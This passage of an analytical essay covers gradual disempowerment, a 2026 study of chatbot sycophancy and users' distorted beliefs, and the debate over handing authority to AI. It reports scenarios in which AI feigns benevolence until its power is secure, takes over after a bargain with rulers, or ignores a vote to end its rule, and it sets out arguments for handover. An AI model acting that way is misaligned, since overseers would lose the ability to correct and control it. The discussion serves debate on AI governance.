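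"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that property and redistribution both depend on the state, which is one of the systems it expects to drift away from human interests. Davidson pointed out that property already depends on the state, but a worker who loses her savings today can still earn a living, while someone who has only savings may starve. People who own assets in the old economy may also not get a share of the new one. In 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, compares capital owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who held the land and the political connections but still missed most of the new wealth.

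*Gradual Disempowerment* also warns that people can come to own things in name only. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends it. But British kings lost their power largely through rebellion and the threat of it, and Charles I was beheaded, so the example fits a violent takeover at least as well as a gradual decline.

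Even if ordinary people lost out, a small elite might not. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* thought that someone would probably get massively rich, such as shareholders or corrupt politicians. Davidson thinks the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could coordinate to keep their power, with truthful AI to warn them of the danger. He guesses that humanity as a whole is about ten times less likely to lose power to well-aligned AI than to suffer either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The paper's authors are less confident that elites would keep their power. A ruler might accept a bargain in which he stays rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI then takes over his domain. Each ruler who accepts puts pressure on his rivals to do the same.

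Davidson's criticism mainly changes the explanation of what goes wrong, since most people would lose their influence in either case. A few dozen rulers could still set and revise goals, but it would be hard to call that humanity's collective agency.

### Could people take control back?

Because the process is gradual, Davidson expects people to notice it and respond, with help from much better AI than they have now. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. They show a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition", though people have often organised to resist or redirect new technologies. He argues that the expectation alone of powerful AI could set off conflicts that change its course long before it arrives.

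This is a gap in the argument, and it makes a smooth decline less likely than the 2025 paper suggests. But people need leverage to resist, and gradual disempowerment weakens their strikes, votes and bargaining power. Mowshowitz likes the idea of asking an aligned AI how to solve the problem, but warns that people may take irreversible steps before they ask.

People could also lose the skills they would need to take back control. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people do. People who decide for themselves get worse results, so they stop doing it, and their judgment, creativity and ability to care for one another decline. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for someone who cannot manage their own affairs. Even if the guardian were excellent, after two generations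 nobody would remember how to manage without one.

Krook mostly describes a loss of personal autonomy, and he assumes from the start that nothing could compensate for it. His mechanism also matters for collective agency because it could make a temporary arrangement permanent. A parliament might keep the legal right to switch off its AI advisers but have no members left who could write a budget without them. How far skills would decline is uncertain, since people keep up some abilities they do not need, such as chess and sailing, and a truly benevolent guardian would presumably encourage them to.

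Chin and colleagues add that humanity's resilience has depended on having many separate parts that fail in different ways. If most institutions ran on a few similar AI systems, they might all fail at the same time, leaving none to correct the others.

### What researchers have measured

The largest relevant study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and two of their colleagues on the study, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also co-written the 2025 paper.

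The study looks at what the researchers call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. In the researchers' example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into caring less about it, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

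A person's true values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for such harm. They used 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's.

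About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, usually because the chatbot agreed too eagerly with what the user already believed. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have around 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% in software development.

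The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them. In another 0.018%, they had done something that did not reflect their values, such as sending a message the chatbot wrote and immediately regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice often don't go back and tell it.

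In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe disempowering potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. People who leave ratings are not typical users, and they may have changed over the year or become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Users gave conversations with disempowering potential a thumbs up more often than average. This fits the worry that people will hand over their judgment willingly, though the researchers note that it could also reflect a real wish to defer.

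All of this falls far short of society-wide loss of control. The study covers one company's chatbot and examines each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether anyone became more dependent over time. It also measures something different, because under its definitions a person can see the world accurately and act on their own values while living in a world that ignores those values. Everyone in the middle column of the table could be fully empowered in this sense. The definitions also exclude most of the skill loss that worries Krook, since forgetting how to navigate by the stars does not count as disempowerment if you have GPS.

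Sharma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, one way the small harms might add up to the large one. Before AI replaces workers outright, people working with AI will compete against people working without it. If those using AI win because they are faster, and their work reflects their own values less well, a growing share of the economy and culture will come from people who are not quite expressing their own views.

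There is less evidence from workplaces. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles, but it describes the wider loss of influence as a possible future that nobody has measured. Employees with the same supervisory job title may have gained authority if they understand the work and can overrule the AI, or lost it if they approve whatever the AI produces.

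## Whether control matters if AI rules well: the handover debate

Gradual disempowerment is a loss that nobody chooses, whereas in a handover people deliberately transfer authority over humanity's future to AI systems they trust to be benevolent. In the best case, that trust is deserved, everyone is safe and prosperous, people still care about what they care about now, and the AI governs better than any parliament has. Anyone who calls even this case a failure has to explain what is wrong with it.

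### The case for handing over

The blogger Scott Alexander defended the idea in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026). According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he separates it from successionism, the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Supporters of handover put human interests first, and think that aligned AI in positions of control may serve them best. Alexander's argument has three steps:

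1. Government exists to help individuals reach their goals.
2. It is therefore a service, and a service is only as good as its results.
3. People may automate a service if AI provides it better.

He describes five versions of AI rule, from limited to total, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. "Kemalist" refers to Turkey, where the army saw itself as guardian of the republic that Kemal Atatürk founded, and more than once removed an elected government and later returned power to civilians. A night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone. In the "God" version, people who had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The writer Ruxandra Teslo thinks Alexander favours this version (*Handing over humanity*, 2026).

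Alexander concludes only that it is permissible for people to hand over control. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reports the stronger claim that if AI proves better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, keeping control would be unreasonable and perhaps wrong. People who hold this view cite self-driving cars as an example, arguing that people should drive far less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

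### Is government only a service?

Passengers in a self-driving car still choose where it goes. Governments also choose goals, such as how much economic growth would justify ruining a coastline. People disagree about these questions, so an AI could not just look up their goals and serve them. It would have to side with some people against others.

Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, argues that even a single person is a coalition of competing wishes, so there is no unified human will for an AI to be aligned with. He adds that any permanent settlement would have permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. Human governments also side with some people against others, and few of us conclude that there should be no government, but the losers of an election can win the next one. Zhou's argument is therefore mainly against rulers nobody can replace, and it applies to kings as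 much as to AI.

The third step also has critics. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, the assumption that AI would govern better is doubtful.

Even if an AI ruled well, people may still want to govern themselves. Teslo objects that humans would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided, which she finds closer to dystopia than utopia. Zhou thinks the only future worth building is one that lets people perfect themselves, and he rejects one that claims to solve all their problems for them. A defender of handover can reply that an AI serving people's goals would serve these goals too, and would leave people towns to run and hard problems to work on. That would satisfy someone who enjoys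 organising things, but not someone who wants her country to govern itself, because the AI could withdraw its permission at any time, even if it never did.

Manuel Quezon, who led the Philippines towards independence from the United States, said he would prefer a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. However bad a Filipino government might be, he added, Filipinos could always change it. That reason treats self-rule as a means of correcting mistakes, although his preference sounds like a claim that self-rule is valuable for its own sake. Many defences of human control mix these two arguments. To tell them apart, we can ask whether the speaker would still object to an AI that was certain to rule well forever. Quezon's stated reason would not apply to such an AI.

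Some people would object to AI rule even if AI ruled well. Mills reports that Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, cited the Book of Genesis to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a secular reason to object. In *Republicanism* (1997), he describes freedom as non-domination, which means that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master may do as she likes all her life, but only because he lets her. On this account, people under an AI they cannot restrain are unfree, however kind it is.

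An AI night watchman that could prevent every war would have to be stronger than all the world's armies. It might interfere with an ordinary person only once in a lifetime, but nobody could resist if it decided to do more, so people could be completely dominated and hardly notice.

The philosopher Matthew Kramer answers Pettit with the case of a gentle giant who is strong enough to subjugate his whole community but prefers to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the neighbours lose freedom only to the extent that the giant is likely to interfere with them, which he is very unlikely to do.

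Kramer's reply is stronger in one respect when the master is an AI. Much of the misery of having a human master comes from his moods, because the slave must flatter him and watch for signs of anger. If an AI's character were fixed and everyone knew it, nobody would need to flatter it. The remaining complaint is that people would live well only by the AI's permission. That seems to me a real loss to some people and no loss to others, and more facts about AI would not make them agree.

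### Trusting a ruler that nobody can remove

Teslo also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent. An AI with other plans would have good reason to behave well until its power was secure, so even a long record of good conduct wouldn't distinguish it from a benevolent one. Alexander makes his "God" version conditional on people having determined "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is aligned. That condition keeps the argument logically sound, but people may never be in a position to act on it. It also matters who has to be satisfied, because a company's engineers might be convinced when most of humanity had never been consulted. Teslo asks where those people's consent comes in.

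How sure people should be that an AI is benevolent before letting it govern depends on what they would give up. If human government is worth 0.7, rule by a truly benevolent AI 1, and rule by an AI that only seemed benevolent 0, a permanent handover is worth making only if the chance of true benevolence is above 70%. If people could undo a bad handover half the time and return to human government, the threshold would fall to about 54%. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would score human government higher, but if they scored it below 1, they would still accept a handover that was likely enough to go well.

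The threshold also falls if human government has poor prospects. An employee of a big AI company told Teslo that handover was not his preferred outcome, but was much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. If human government is worth only 0.3 because it will probably end in disaster, a permanent handover is worth making at any chance above 30%. He and Teslo could therefore disagree about handover even if they valued self-government equally.

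### Keeping the right to take control back

Letting people revoke AI rule would answer several of these objections. Pettit describes a man who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. When she refuses him a drink tonight, she interferes with him but does not dominate him, because he controls the arrangement. AI rule that people could end at a year's notice might be similar. Zhou's losers would get another chance. People could correct a mistake about the AI's character, and they would keep their collective agency, so this would be more delegation than handover.

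A temporary handover of power can become permanent. The Roman republic appointed dictators in emergencies for up to six months, and for about three centuries they gave their power back. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit, and Caesar took it for life. A promise to return power is dependable only while someone else can enforce it, and nobody could enforce it against an AI that ran the army and the power grid.

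People would also have to notice that something was wrong. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Voters might then have to ask the AI itself whether it should stay in power. Its opponents might also be unable to organise in private. Zhou found that the AI model Claude Fable 5.2 could often identify him as the author of his unpublished essays, so they could struggle to write anonymously. And if people had lost the skills that Krook worries about, or the AI had altered them to love their subordination, a legal right to revoke its rule would be of little use.

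Even a sincere AI would face a conflict if people voted to end its rule and it correctly predicted that millions would die as a result. If it cared only about outcomes, it would have a reason to ignore the vote or to talk people out of holding one. To obey, it would have to give people's decision some weight regardless of the consequences, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that government is only a service. Developers do try to build in some of this deference. An Anthropic spokesperson, for example, told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

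### Free people who do not govern: the Culture

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe perhaps the most attractive version of AI rule in fiction. Hugely intelligent machines called Minds run a civilisation without poverty or money. Its human citizens live for centuries, change their bodies as they please and rarely have to do anything they don't want to. Parekh reports that Elon Musk calls the novels the best picture of an AI future, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once called the Culture the closest picture of a good one.

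The Culture's citizens have about as much personal autonomy as anyone could want. Their collective agency is harder to judge. In a 1994 essay, Banks wrote that the Culture decides public questions by referendum and that anyone may propose one. Citizens even vote on whether to go to war, and a faction that opposes the war breaks away. But the Minds know far more than the voters and run almost everything the voters would need to act against them. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a machine blackmails the hero into a mission, and he learns only at the end that its real purpose was to bring down an empire.

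Many readers would happily move to the Culture, which suggests that personal autonomy gives people much of what they want from freedom. But they are comparing it with their own lives, in which they already have little say over where civilisation is going, and they are not choosing for everyone forever. Citizens of the Culture can also leave for societies that no Mind runs, while people under a single AI that governed all of humanity would have nowhere to go. Readers also know that the Minds are mostly kind because Banks wrote them that way, but Horza, the main character of *Consider Phlebas* (1987), distrusts them enough to fight for the Culture's enemies.

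On Pettit's account, personal autonomy cannot be enough, because each citizen's freedom still depends on the goodwill of whoever governs. Someone who values control only as protection could accept AI rule if something else protected people equally well. In the Culture, the Minds' own character provides that protection.

### Who stands where in late 2026

AI executives began arguing publicly about handover in autumn 2026. Their companies are rivals, and Anthropic was holding its initial public offering that November, so each executive had commercial reasons to look trustworthy or to make a competitor look sinister.

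In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked what he calls the "silent consensus", a widespread belief in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He published a version of the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him explaining that people accept the belief because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. Ball objected that believers would have predicted far more joblessness by now, given what AI can already do. That is evidence about how fast the change is happening more than about where it will end. He conceded that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, many basic tenets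 of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

In November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, also rejected a "handover" of society. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on these limits and have safeguards in place before each step up. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, because the statement describes the limits as "evolving", and limits that rise whenever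 AI improves may never stop anything.

The claims about Anthropic rest partly on anonymous sources familiar with internal discussions, who told Mills that some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cites evidence that readers can check. An old company slide described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and Amodei said in a February interview that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

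Amodei responded the day the report appeared. Castro quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and arguing that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug, and accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him. Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his previous remarks.

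Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Parekh reports that one co-founder, Tom Brown, spoke of expecting a "handoff" in a 2025 interview. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggested one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He offered this as a possibility, so it does not show that his denial is insincere. But an AI that decided everyone's income would be both performing a task and governing, so his distinction between the two does not always hold.

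Nobody has good figures on how common these views are. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, but she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, and her estimate includes people who are merely resigned to handover. Williams repeats the figure as the share who support it. He also calls handover extremely unpopular with the public, which is plausible, but the polling in Castro's article covers related subjects rather than handover itself. For example, 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community, but many of them may have objected because of their electricity bills.

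### Is there an alternative?

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that most people who reject handover have no workable plan to avoid it. He considers every alternative he knows of either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. He thinks most AI companies know that handover is unpopular and a poor solution, and that they talk vaguely about democracy because they have nothing better.

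The most specific alternative he discusses is computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal that people stay in control by monitoring AI systems closely. Aligned systems would also have to stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to stop the misaligned ones from endangering the world. Barak accepts that this would require a cap on the pace of progress, and he does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Competition also makes it harder to keep people in control. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" observes that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that organisations have done well for decades by handing more of themselves over to machines.

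Even if Mowshowitz is right, handover may not be good. In the earlier calculation, human government might be worth 0.3 in a world with superintelligence and 0.7 without it. A person could then prefer handover to the other ways of living with superintelligence and still think that building it was a mistake. Executives who reject handover but keep building have a harder position to defend, because they need to explain how people would stay in charge of something much more capable than they are.

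Altman and Brockman's limits would be part of an answer if they were strict and every company followed them. But a government could not enforce such limits without knowing how much of their research the companies had already handed to AI. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research wants companies to start giving governments this information.
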